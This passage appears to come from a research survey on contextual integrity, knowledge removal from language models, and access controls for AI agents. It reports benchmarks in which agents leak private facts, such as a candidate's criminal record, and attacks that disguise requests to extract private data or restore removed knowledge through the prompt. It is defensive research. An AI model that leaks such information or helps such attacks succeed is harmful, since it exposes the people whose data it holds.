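The hospital example assumes that everyone accepts the three norms. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis asks what would happen if they did not and the dispute went to court. A neutral judge would first have to decide what the context is. Nissenbaum has compared using a search engine to using a public library, where readers expect confidentiality. Google could reply that its users are customers, or even the product it sells to advertisers, and advertisers and website owners might each describe the context differently. The judge would then have to weigh autonomy, security, efficiency and other values that the theory does not rank.

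Diamantis expects this freedom to benefit the better-funded side. A company that loses can change its practice slightly and try again. If it wins, the practice may eventually become an established norm, which the theory presumes to be legitimate. This is a prediction about a legal standard that courts have not adopted, and Diamantis does not argue that any rival theory would do better.

Nissenbaum concedes that a norm may be established only because powerful people favour it, and she relies on the three-layer evaluation to expose such cases. The evaluation does not help Diamantis's judge much, because the values conflict at that stage. A statute would help more if it named the recipients and conditions in advance, as HIPAA does for psychotherapy notes. But legislators would then argue over the values, and Diamantis thinks industry can capture legislators more easily than it can capture judges.

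Nissenbaum acknowledges that it may be impossible to find an established norm to compare a new technology with. With an AI assistant, even the roles are uncertain. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, mention researchers who treat an AI agent as the sender without specifying its role in the context. The hospital's assistant could count as a clerk who fetches charts, a colleague who gives opinions, or a reference book, and patients might expect different things of each.

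Nissenbaum responds by skipping the comparison, describing the flow by its five parameters and going straight to the three layers. This makes a judgment possible, but it gives up the presumption in favour of settled practice, so the result depends even more on the contested values that worry Diamantis. The formal version avoids the problem by allowing only flows that a positive norm permits. That is a safe default for patient records, but it also blocks useful flows until somebody writes a norm for them.

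### Facts that the system can infer

A filter can withhold the right document without keeping the information in it secret. A physiotherapist may have no access to a patient's HIV clinic notes, yet the medication list she needs for her work may make the diagnosis obvious. An AI assistant that reads the list for her can draw the same conclusion and put it in a summary.

Nissenbaum discusses similar inferences by companies. The retailer Target identified pregnant customers from their purchases, and Facebook can infer that a user is gay from the user's network of friends. She argues that the same norms apply to information about a pregnancy even when someone deduces it from purchases of vitamins and toiletries. This is her reply to the usual defence, that a company holding the underlying data legitimately may infer whatever it likes from them. The possibility of inference may even justify tighter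 limits on the underlying data, just as the United States restricted the flow of Social Security numbers after their role in identity fraud became clear.

Her reply settles which norm applies but not how to enforce it. In the formal model, the sender tags each message with the types of information it carries, and the norms apply to those tags, so a list tagged "medications" will pass even if it reveals that a patient has HIV. The hospital could withhold the list, which would hinder treatment, or check the assistant's answers for diagnoses the user is not allowed to see, which amounts to regulating output.

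People outside the hospital can make inferences too. If the assistant emails a patient's employer about an absence and mentions which clinic he is attending, the employer may guess his condition. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters on finished messages have particular difficulty with such disclosures, because the protected fact may not appear in the text.

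The theory is weakest for what Nissenbaum calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks and satellite coordinates. People have no norms about these until someone interprets them, for example by inferring from the clicks that a person searched for a disease. The vectors in a retrieval index raise a similar problem, because patients have no expectations about a list of numbers, even if software can recover the original text from it.

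### How faithfully researchers apply the theory

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu examined nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models. They checked each against four tenets: that privacy means appropriate flow, that appropriate flows conform to norms, that a flow has five parameters, and that an evaluator must test the norms for ethical legitimacy. Seven of the nine specified all five parameters. Only one treated privacy as appropriate flow, while the others measured leaks of sensitive data, data minimisation or compliance with the law. None met the tenets on norms and on ethical legitimacy.

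The nine works mostly used statutes or survey answers in place of norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Surveys can err in the opposite direction, since patients may dislike requiring doctors to report diseases even though reporting serves the purposes of medicine. None of the nine tested whether a model's verdict changed with the order of the answer options, so some verdicts may reflect that order more than the model's judgment. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) report in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that studies of human-computer interaction likewise identify appropriate flows but rarely use the full framework to evaluate them.

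The criticism needs some qualification, because the 2006 formal model, which Nissenbaum co-wrote, also took norms from legislation. A statute is therefore an acceptable input. In 2019 she added that a reader may accept some of her four theses and not the rest. Researchers make a mistake when they conclude too much from a system built this way. If it reproduces HIPAA's rules, it complies with HIPAA, but those rules may still permit flows that are wrong. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept partial uses of the theory as long as researchers do not claim to have protected privacy in its full sense.

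A regulator enforcing an access rule differs from these researchers because its job is to measure compliance with the written norm. The criticism applies more strongly to whoever drafts the rule, because copying an existing statute or polling the public would not settle whether the norm should be enforced against a new kind of system.

### Dangerous knowledge with no data subject

Nissenbaum (2007) offered contextual integrity as a way to evaluate transfers of personal information, not as a full definition of privacy. The theory takes into account the data subject, the person the information is about, but a laboratory method for making a virus more transmissible has no data subject.

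Nissenbaum draws one comparison with physical danger. Terrorists have made bombs from ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which farmers buy for ordinary reasons. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security proposed requiring anyone who bought more than a set amount to register. She uses the case to argue that harmless ingredients can make a dangerous product, and that this danger can justify conditions on the ingredients. Her subject is personal data, but the reasoning also applies to an assistant that assembles a hazardous method from individually harmless articles.

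The hospital could therefore write a rule for its literature index in nearly the same form as its rules for patient records, specifying the sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle. The rule could let the index send methods for enhancing viruses to virologists in approved laboratories, provided a safety officer agrees and the system logs the search. But the hospital would need a different justification, because its rules for patient records rest on a long-established norm of confidentiality, while the established norm for published science is openness. Nissenbaum's presumption would count against the restriction, so the hospital would have to defend it by showing how much harm it prevents.

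## Experiments on removing knowledge from the corpus

A hospital that blocks unapproved users from its literature index gains little if its AI assistant can describe the same virus-enhancing methods from its weights. To test how much a system can still answer after it loses a source, several research groups built models that keep some knowledge outside the weights, removed that knowledge, and asked the same questions again.

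### A removable store for risky text

Copyright prompted one of the first experiments. Retraining a model every time an author objects would be very expensive, so Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, divided text by legal risk. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) only on public-domain or permissively licensed text. They put riskier text, such as copyrighted books, news, private emails and clinical notes, in a datastore that the model searches only while it runs.

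The version they tested most had a training corpus of about 100 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Some 59 percent of it was computer code and 27 percent legal text, so the model was poor at predicting novels or news. Min and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Over eight kinds of text that were mostly missing from its training, the model's average perplexity was 19.0. Pythia, a model of similar size whose training text was mostly copyrighted or otherwise restricted, scored 11.3. With the datastore, SILO scored 12.0, which closes about 90 percent of the gap:

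(19.0 − 12.0) / (19.0 − 11.3) ≈ 0.91

That result depends on how the model used the datastore. For every token in the store, the software saved a vector representing the text that came before it. When the model was about to predict a token, the software found the stored contexts most similar to the current one, noted which tokens had followed them, and blended this evidence with the model's own prediction:

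P(next token) = λ · P(model) + (1 − λ) · P(datastore)

Here λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Min and colleagues also tried retrieval-augmented generation, which most deployed assistants use, but it closed only 27 percent of the gap. Both figures come from favourable conditions, since each kind of text had its own datastore of similar material.

One experiment used the seven Harry Potter novels to simulate an author withdrawing their work. It measured how well the model predicted each novel with the other six in the datastore, and again after all seven were removed. Average perplexity rose from 12.9 to 16.5, compared with 17.4 for the model with no datastore. Removal therefore eliminated 3.6 points of the datastore's 4.5-point improvement, and the other books in the datastore accounted for the rest. The experiment tested only the prediction of prose, so it does not show whether the model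 could still answer a question about the plot.

Min and colleagues can guarantee that a text deleted from the datastore no longer contributes to the system's output through the datastore. This guarantee is useful because they had also kept the text out of training. They add that the system can still copy passages from the texts that remain, and that its operator may need permission to store those texts.

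### Models trained to look facts up

SILO separates knowledge by source, while *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) separates it by kind, with specific facts in a database and general language ability in the weights. Zhao and colleagues later renamed the design Limited Memory Language Models.

Each database entry has an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon", "birth date" and "15 August 1769". GPT-4o marked such facts in a small sample of documents, and a smaller model trained on that sample then marked them in a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries and a training text with a lookup before each marked fact. In a sentence about Napoleon, for example, the words "born on" are followed by a query for his birth date, the value the database returns,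 and then the date from the original sentence.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make every next token more likely. Zhao and colleagues left the returned values out of that calculation, so the quantity that training minimises is

L(θ) = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

summed over every token except the returned values and the marker that closes each lookup. The training therefore gives the model no reason to predict the date before the database supplies it. When the date appears again in the sentence itself, the model can copy it. It learns when to ask and how to use the answer.

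With 382 million parameters, the model correctly completed 58.1 percent of the statements in T-REx, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 52.0 percent for an ordinary model trained on the same text. The database also made facts easy to remove. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, using a somewhat larger model that they had fine-tuned to look up facts about them. After they deleted the entries covering 5 percent of the data, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never trained on those facts, and its other abilities did not suffer. But invented authors are an easy case, because the weights could not already contain facts about them, as they might for real authors.

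Zhao and colleagues also found that the 382-million-parameter model still completed 38.5 percent of the T-REx statements with the database switched off. Some of these would have been lucky guesses. For example, one statement is about the occupation of an Indian man born in 1968, the expected answer is "actor", and the test accepts the right word anywhere among the model's first five answers. Even so, Zhao and colleagues accept that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

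A successor, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has the same weakness. It replaces the written query with a vector taken from the model's internal state, and the rigid entries with free text. Its largest database has about 2.2 billion entries. With a smaller database built from Wikipedia, a model with only 360 million parameters scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, about level with GPT-4o mini. Without the database it scored 0.5, so removing the database removed nearly all of that ability.

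On PopQA, which asks about less famous people and things, the same model fell from 50.6 to 17.3 without its database. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 18.9. On that test, moving facts into a database let the system answer many more questions correctly but hardly reduced how many it could answer from its weights alone.

### An audit of 12,228 deletions

A correct answer after a deletion can come from the weights or from another entry in the database, and an overall score does not distinguish them. In July 2026, Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separated the two for each fact. They took the 382-million-parameter model and asked it the same question under three conditions:

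- **Full:** the fact is in the database and lookups are on.
- **Deleted, lookups on:** the fact is gone, but the model can search everything else.
- **Deleted, lookups off:** the model has only its weights.

For a fact f, parametric leakage L(f) is 1 if the model gives the deleted answer with lookups off, and 0 otherwise. Retrieval-mediated correctness R(f) is 1 if the model gives the right answer with lookups on but not with lookups off, and 0 otherwise. Averaging each over all deletions gives a rate.

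Raeesi and Roed deleted each entry along with all its aliases, meaning entries that state the same fact under other names for the subject or relation. They then checked that no equivalent entry was left. They used the database that Zhao's group had released and twelve small ones of their own, four each on countries, politicians and sports. The four databases on each topic differed in what surrounded the target fact. In total, they deleted 2,038 entries and asked about each in six wordings, for 12,228 tests.

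Parametric leakage was 0.11 percent, or about 14 answers. The share of questions that the model still answered correctly by any route varied much more:

| Database | How it stores the target fact | Still correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Among 54.6 million entries drawn from Wikipedia | 0.7% |
| Base | In one standard entry | 3.7% |
| Alias | Only under alternative names | 6.2% |
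| Collision | Beside similar facts with different answers | 7.2% |
| Noise | Beside differently worded entries with the same answer | 13.6% |

A model can still look up an answer after the entry that most directly states it has been deleted. For example, a Noise database on countries contains the entry (United States, capital, Washington, D.C.), which in the full condition exactly matches a question about the capital. Raeesi and Roed then delete that entry and leave lookups on. The deletion misses another entry, which gives Washington, D.C. as the seat of government of the "Government of United States", because its subject and relation both differ and so it is not an alias. The lookup finds this entry, and the model answers "Washington, D.C."

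With lookups off, the model would have to recall the capital from memory. In the Noise tests on countries, it recalled the deleted answer in 2 of 1,080 trials. If it can't recall the capital here either, then L(f) = 0 and R(f) = 1, and the answer came entirely from the entry that the deletion missed.

The model fails differently with the Collision database. After the deletion, the closest remaining entry gives the largest city in the United States, and the model names New York City as the capital. Deleting a record may therefore cause the model to give a confident false answer, which could matter more to an insurer's customer than a refusal to answer.

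Raeesi and Roed also counted how often the model answered correctly without retrieving an entry equivalent to the deleted one. This rate matched retrieval-mediated correctness almost exactly in every database. They prove that the match follows from the definitions. If the weights leak nothing, every correct answer after deletion counts as retrieval-mediated, and if the deletion is complete, none of those answers can rest on an equivalent entry. The match is therefore a sign that they deleted thoroughly. The evidence about forgetting is instead how often the model still answers correctly after deletion, and how that rate changes with the database.

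The figure of 13.6 percent understates the problem. With the full Noise databases, the model answered only about a third of the questions correctly, so after the deletions it could still answer roughly two-fifths of what it could answer before. The figure also averages over topics with very different results. The model still gave between 23 and 46 percent of the deleted answers about countries, depending on the wording, and about 4 or 5 percent of those about sports. It gave almost none about politicians, but it had failed on those questions even with the full database.

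The leakage figure may also be too low, because the scoring required an exact match. In one group of tests on countries, the model's answers with lookups off contained on average 18 percent of the words in the correct answers, but none counted as correct. Some may have included the right answer within longer text. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 38.5 percent comes from other facts and a much looser scoring rule, so neither number is a reliable estimate of how much this model retains.

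Other choices probably raised the remainder. The lookup software returned the closest entry even when nothing in the database closely matched the query, whereas the original design returned "unknown". A stricter setting might have blocked some of the near misses. The twelve test databases were also tiny and designed to cause errors. The result for the released database is based on only 100 facts, with 4 correct answers in 600 tests.

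Raeesi and Roed conclude that the database administrator, more than the model, determines what this kind of system forgets. For the insurer, deleting the note on claim 4471 is not enough if an email summarising it is still in the corpus. A customer who relies on a legal right to erasure would want both deleted. Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting every entry whose vector lies within some distance of the target, or storing all versions of a fact as pointers to a single record. The first remedy risks deleting entries that should stay, since the entry on the largest city is also close to the one on the capital. The second requires the operator to recognise two versions of a fact as the same when they arrive, which is hard for ordinary letters and notes.

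Finding that a record is missing from the database is only a partial check. A better test is to ask the deployed system for the information in several wordings, with retrieval turned on.

### Models that never learned the subject

The facts in these audits were harmless, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined dual-use biology, knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons. It tested whether a model could be kept ignorant of such knowledge from the start. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full training text and some on a filtered version.

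The filter first checked each document for key terms and passed the more than 90 percent that contained too few of them. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then select which of the remaining documents to discard. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded all the remaining documents, about 8 percent of those in the main stage of training. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

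O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about topics such as virology and the history of bioweapons. The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge and are fairly harmless themselves. Many contain clues to the right answer, and always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent, so the group also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

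They then tested whether the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when a source supplied it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert working alone and trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. The models took the test "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the input. Given the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one, so filtering had removed the knowledge without removing the ability to use it.

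The open-book questions were designed to be easy for anyone who could read the passage. The test shows that a filtered model can pick the right statement out of an abstract, but not that it could follow a long laboratory protocol or work out why an experiment failed.

Circuit breaking is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking were less able to answer correctly when given the abstract than models that had only been filtered. Filtering held up much better than circuit breaking when people retrained the models, though no safeguard withstood every attack.

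O'Brien and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the open-book result could be useful to companies that keep their weights private. Such a company could train a model without dual-use knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could search only when working for trusted users, such as virologists. Licences for sensitive biological data already require someone to decide who counts as trusted.

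This suggestion is close to the rule imagined for the hospital's literature index, and it explains what that rule would need to work. Nobody has tested it, but the experiment supports its two main assumptions, that the model knows little without the source and that it can use the source when given it. With an open-weight model, the second assumption becomes a weakness because anyone who has the papers can supply them, and many are on the public web.

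### Knowledge that a user can put back

A year earlier, *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) had argued that this problem affects every method of removing knowledge from a model. "Ununlearning" is the paper's term for supplying, through the model's input, knowledge that the model has lost or never had.

Their example is a developer who does not want a model to reason about tigers. Suppose the developer removes the concept perfectly. The model still understands ears, tails, size and stripes, because it needs them for cats and zebras. A user can describe a large striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again under another name. If the developer removed stripes as well, the model would no longer understand zebras. No removal method can do better than never having trained on tigers, and even a model that never did so fails the developer's aim. In symbols, if M is the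 original model, M′ the model after removal and x a question about the forbidden subject, then with a suitable prompt

M(x) ≈ M′(prompt + x)

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer must also filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect such filters to be imperfect, partly because harm depends on context. Refusals can help a malicious user by showing which recipes are worth having.

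The paper presents an argument but no experiments. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* supports the simpler part of that argument, since each abstract contained the answer. The test did not examine the stronger claim, illustrated by the tiger example, that a model can assemble forbidden knowledge from permitted pieces. That claim becomes more worrying as models get better at reasoning.

How well access rules work depends on the kind of knowledge they restrict. Shumailov and colleagues set privacy aside, and their argument is weaker for private facts. A model that understands chemistry may be able to work out a reaction it has never read about, but it can't work out from general knowledge that claim 4471 was refused last March. It can sometimes infer a private fact from related records, such as a diagnosis from a patient's medication list, but an operator can restrict those records too.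 Restricting the ordinary chemistry from which a model could derive a dangerous reaction would make the model worse for students and chemists.

A user who already has a paper can also paste it into the prompt, regardless of the access rule. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could usually find the same harmful information as a search tool without the model, so the model adds limited help. That seems right for a single fact in an abstract, but less obviously so for a user who has twenty papers and cannot understand them.

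### What the developer left out of training

These experiments show that the value of an access rule depends on what was included in the training text before the system existed. If private information, such as a claims file, was never in that text, withholding it from the corpus normally withholds it from the system. If the model learned the information from the public web, closing the corpus removes a convenient, citable source, but the model retains the knowledge. Dual-use biology falls in the second group unless the developer filtered it out of the training text.

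Only the developer can filter training data, and only before or during training. An insurer or hospital that buys a finished model has to accept the knowledge it already contains. A legislator who wants to limit access to hazardous science by restricting corpora would therefore need a second rule governing what developers may train on, or at least what they must disclose. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Without that information, a deployer cannot tell whether restricting a corpus will make any difference.

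The results may also not carry over to the models that hospitals and insurers use. The largest model in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, and the one in the deletion audit has 382 million. As Feldman and colleagues note, models recall more facts as they grow and as each fact appears more often in their training data. The leakage rate of 0.11 percent comes from a model trained to look things up. An ordinary commercial model connected to a corpus has not been trained this way, so it should leak well-known facts far more often.

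Nearly all the tests concern short facts, which suit deletion because each can be stored in a single entry. Zhao and colleagues say they do not yet know how to separate out knowledge that does not fit that form. A skill, such as recognising why a cell culture keeps dying, comes from many documents, and no single one contains it. Behavioural tendencies are even harder to remove. Earlier attempts to filter toxic text out of training data did not reliably produce safer models. O'Brien and colleagues compared their work with those attempts and suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but not for general behavioural tendencies.

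A regulator can test whether a particular restriction would work without waiting for larger experiments. Raeesi and Roed propose applying their three conditions to ordinary systems that retrieve documents, and the third condition is the easiest to run. The regulator can switch retrieval off and ask the model questions that the restricted documents answer. If the model answers them correctly, closing the corpus will not keep the information from users. If it fails, that is encouraging but weaker evidence, because a differently worded question might still get the answer.

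## Experiments on limiting what agents may read and send

If a fact is missing from a model's weights, as the notes on claim 4471 should be, a user can learn it from the system only if the system retrieves or sends it. A deployer can instruct the model to decide what information each person may receive, or leave that decision to software the model cannot override. Several research groups tested these approaches in 2026, mostly in simulated offices and clinics.

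### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose a claims officer may see 2 percent of the chunks in the insurer's retrieval corpus, and the system returns the 20 chunks closest to a question. If the software searches first and then removes the forbidden chunks, and if permission is unrelated to relevance, the average number left is

20 × 0.02 = 0.4

The chance that nothing is left is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent. If the software instead applies the permissions first and searches only what remains, the officer gets 20 chunks, as long as she is allowed to see at least that many.

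Fetching more results can make up for a late filter, but the search would have to fetch 1,000 chunks to keep 20 on average, and it would still fall short nearly half the time. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) gives the general condition. If the software fetches α times as many results as it needs, it runs short exactly when the forbidden share of those results exceeds 1 − 1/α, which is 98 percent when α is 50. That share depends on the question. An officer's question about her own claims will mostly match files she may read, while one about another department's work may match almost only files she may not read. When an operator withdraws a permission, an early filter inside the search index may apply the change later than a check against the master record would.

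Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, studied systems in which several organisations share one database. Without a filter, searches returned another organisation's data in 98 to 100 percent of their probes. They argue that filtering either before or after the search keeps that data from the model, but that filtering afterwards leaves fewer of the right documents as the corpus grows. They recommend databases that apply the filter during the search.

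*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, cites a less favourable result for late filters. In that experiment, searching first and filtering afterwards exposed forbidden text in 86.1 percent of queries. The two findings probably differ in what they count as exposure. A late filter can keep a passage out of the answer after another component, such as a model that re-ranks the results, has read it. If the filter runs before every model, its position affects the completeness of the results more than the secrecy of the documents.

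A deployer also has to apply the filter everywhere. According to *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), programmers working with n tools and m database tables have up to n × m places to forget it. An insurer with 12 tools and 30 tables would have up to 360. Each omission returns somebody else's records without an error message. The paper therefore recommends building the filter into the database, so that no tool can send a query without it. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, did this with 50,000 documents and eliminated leakage between organisations. However, according to Liu and colleagues, only 0.2 percent leaked before the change, so the benchmark left little room for improvement.

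An agent may write its own database query to fetch a claim's status. A small test in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) examined whether models keep such queries within the rows that a user's role permits. The violation rate was 50.34 percent for DeepSeek-Coder and 2.82 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends taking the access decision away from the model and checking three things before the query runs. For the insurer, these would be whether the officer may see claim 4471, whether her role covers claims data, and whether the software must mask fields such as the claimant's bank details.

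### Checking tool calls at a gateway

A permission filter cannot control where the assistant sends what it has read, as in the hospital example, but a tool gateway can. It uses an allow-list, a list of the only calls it will let through:

1. The model proposes a call, such as an email with a recipient and a text.
2. The gateway stops the call before it runs and identifies the user behind it.
3. It looks for the tool on the list for that user's role, and refuses the call if the tool is not there.
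4. It checks the call's arguments, such as the recipient's address or the claim number.
5. It runs the call with the user's own permissions and records the result.

Arceo and Narsing note that agents often call tools with their own credentials, which may allow more access than the user's. The fifth step corrects this. They also recommend running the whole loop of model and tools on the deployer's server, because someone running it on their own computer could skip the checks.

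An allow-list can stop an assistant handling an insurance claim from emailing a stranger, but it can't stop the assistant from mentioning the claimant's illness when it tells an approved repair firm where the burst water heater is. Preventing that requires some record of where the text came from.

### Labels that follow the data

Information flow control supplies this record. The software labels data when the agent reads it, copies the label to anything the agent writes afterwards, and checks the label before the agent sends anything out. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, applied the method to personal assistants in a system called FlowSeal.

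In simplified form, a protected record has a high label and an outside recipient a low one. When the agent reads a protected record, its working memory takes on the high label, and so does any message it then writes. The software lets a message m go to a recipient r only if

label(m) ≤ label(r), or checker(m, protected records) = safe

Without the second condition, an assistant that had read a single claim could never again write to anyone outside the company. The checker is a separate language model that sees only the protected records and the proposed message, so the person making the request cannot argue with it. A record's owner can also authorise a particular recipient, which raises that recipient's label for the record. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can reach an unauthorised recipient through a tool call only if the checker makes a mistake. The proof assumes that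 the labels are right and that every outgoing call passes through the software.

Labels can also name people. The assistant in Sibo Liu's *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) labels each fact with who was present when it learned it. It adds the fact to the model's input only if everyone in the current conversation was there, or if someone has explicitly granted them access. A summary that draws on several conversations is available only to people who took part in all of them. Across 10,000 simulated histories, none of the 200,000 inputs contained a forbidden fact, whereas ordinary search included at least one in 82 percent of its inputs. The share of relevant facts the assistant found was also 30 percentage points higher than with ordinary search, because forbidden facts no longer took up places among the top five results.

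### Leaving the judgment to the model

Many deployed assistants have no such labels, and the model decides what to pass on. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, tested nine models on 125 invented workplace tasks, such as reporting to a manager or writing to a client. Each task came with four facts that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not receive. A language model played the part of the email, calendar and chat tools, and mixed the sensitive facts into ordinary documents. The agent had to work out for itself which were which. GPT-5.2 then checked the agent's final message for each fact, which gave three scores:

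- **Leakage:** the share of sensitive facts that the agent disclosed
- **Violation:** the share of tasks in which it disclosed at least one
- **Conveyance:** the share of necessary facts that it passed on

Violation rates ranged from 15.80 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.87 percent for Grok-3, which also had the highest leakage, at 26.66 percent. DeepSeek-R1's low rate is less impressive because it conveyed only 53 percent of the necessary facts. GPT-5 conveyed 93 percent and committed violations in 27.83 percent of tasks. Across models and types of recipient, agents that conveyed more also tended to leak more.

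Using more capable models did not prevent leaks. The larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than the smaller ones, perhaps because the smaller ones overlooked sensitive details in long documents. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer helped only slightly. When the user listed sources for it to consult, its violation rate nearly doubled and it conveyed less of what the recipient needed.

The models in CI-Work date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones show the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) tested 12 agents on AgentCIScope, a set of 936 tasks in working copies of applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each agent combined a model with the software framework that runs it. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to send an engineering manager an update on job candidates. The files mention that one candidate disclosed a criminal record, which the manager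 does not need to know. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra included this information in the update.

On a single run, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. All 12 agents completed at least 93.8 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6 percent of tasks in another framework, OpenClaw, so the leak rate does not depend on the model alone. When an agent attempted each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than on the first run.

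Agents protected information that looks sensitive better than information whose sensitivity depends on the recipient. On average, they leaked 17.1 percent of credit card details but 84.7 percent of personal preferences.

The leak rates do not estimate how often agents leak in ordinary work. Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that tempt an agent to share too much, for instance by asking for the source's exact wording, and kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. Like Fu and colleagues, they also withheld the privacy policy from the agents they tested. Both benchmarks therefore test whether a model can infer an unstated norm more than whether it would follow a written one.

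### Giving the model better instructions

Telling the model to be careful helps a little. In CI-Work, instructing GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced its violations from 27.83 to 21.31 percent, but also lowered its conveyance from 93 to 81 percent. Asking it to reason about the sender, the recipient and each piece of information led to a similar violation rate of 22.13 percent and preserved slightly more of the message.

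Staab and colleagues went further with PrivacyFlow, which makes the model plan before it acts. The model rates how sensitive each item is, records where it came from and why, and lists who would receive it. It then simulates what each recipient could infer, given what they already know. A final step approves the plan, blocks it, revises it or asks the user. A second copy of the model carries out the approved plan.

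PrivacyFlow was tested on PrivacyBench, which has 986 sequences of about six tasks each. New emails and calendar entries arrive between tasks, and a hidden list specifies who may know each sensitive fact. The table compares each model with and without PrivacyFlow. The task score averages a model judge's ratings, where 1 means the agent did everything the user wanted.

| Model | Tasks with a leak | Sequences with no leak | Task score |
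|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8% → 3.4% | 51.6% → 81.7% | 0.85 → 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% → 5.0% | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.97 → 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% → 6.6% | 37.8% → 68.8% | 0.96 → 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6% → 4.9% | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.9% → 9.3% | 13.0% → 58.8% | 0.89 → 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 14.6% → 69.8% | 0.90 → 0.72 |

Small error rates add up over a working day. Gemini 3.8 Flash avoided a leak on 89.5 percent of tasks. If errors were independent, it would complete six tasks without a leak 51 percent of the time (0.895^6), close to the 52.9 percent that Staab and colleagues observed. Even with PrivacyFlow, about a quarter of its sequences contained a leak.

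PrivacyFlow did much better than a plain privacy instruction, which changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 points and made Gemini 3.8 Flash worse. But with PrivacyFlow, Gemini 3.8 Flash took almost four times as long to run. Some models also relied heavily on asking the user, and GPT-5.4 asked in 89 percent of tasks. The simulated user approved most plans. A busy claims officer might also approve most of them, but without reading them.

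PrivacyFlow still relies on instructing the model. Staab and colleagues say that nothing in the software forces the second copy of the model to follow the approved plan, and the first copy may approve a bad one. A law that required deployers to use such a method would depend on the model's judgment at every step.

### Enforcing the limit outside the agent

Shim and colleagues make the closest comparison between instructed and enforced limits, because they tested both on the same scenarios with the same agent model, DeepSeek-V3.2. In each of 105 scenarios, an outsider tries to get one person's private information from an assistant that works for somebody else and holds the information legitimately. The outsider disguises the request as ordinary collaborative work, so the assistant may not recognise it as a request for information.

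The researchers compared FlowSeal with several existing defences. Three instructed the assistant to obtain consent before sharing, using instructions that an earlier project had refined through repeated simulated attacks. Another used a language model to screen outgoing messages. The table gives the share of private items leaked under the disguised request, the share of harmless tasks completed, and the share of private records that the assistant delivered when their owner was willing to consent.

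| Defence | Leaked | Harmless tasks completed | Authorised records delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent instructions | 31.8% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
| Consent procedure in fixed steps | 52.2% | 44.7% | 66.6% |
| Revised consent procedure | 51.8% | 60.7% | 61.0% |
| Model that screens outgoing messages | 62.2% | 25.1% | 85.6% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% | 32.7% |

FlowSeal leaked far less than any of the instructions and completed almost as many harmless tasks as the best of them. Its advantage depends on the attack. The fixed-step procedure leaked only 1.9 to 3.0 percent against the older attacks it was designed to resist, so FlowSeal had little left to prevent. Instructions failed against attacks their designers had not foreseen.

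The last column shows that when sharing was the right outcome, FlowSeal delivered about half as many records as the consent instructions did. The assistant asked for consent less often, and the software blocked messages that lacked it. This would be a serious defect for an insurer whose staff send claim details to repairers and doctors all day. The harmless tasks could not reveal whether FlowSeal blocks legitimate sharing, because they did not call for any private information.

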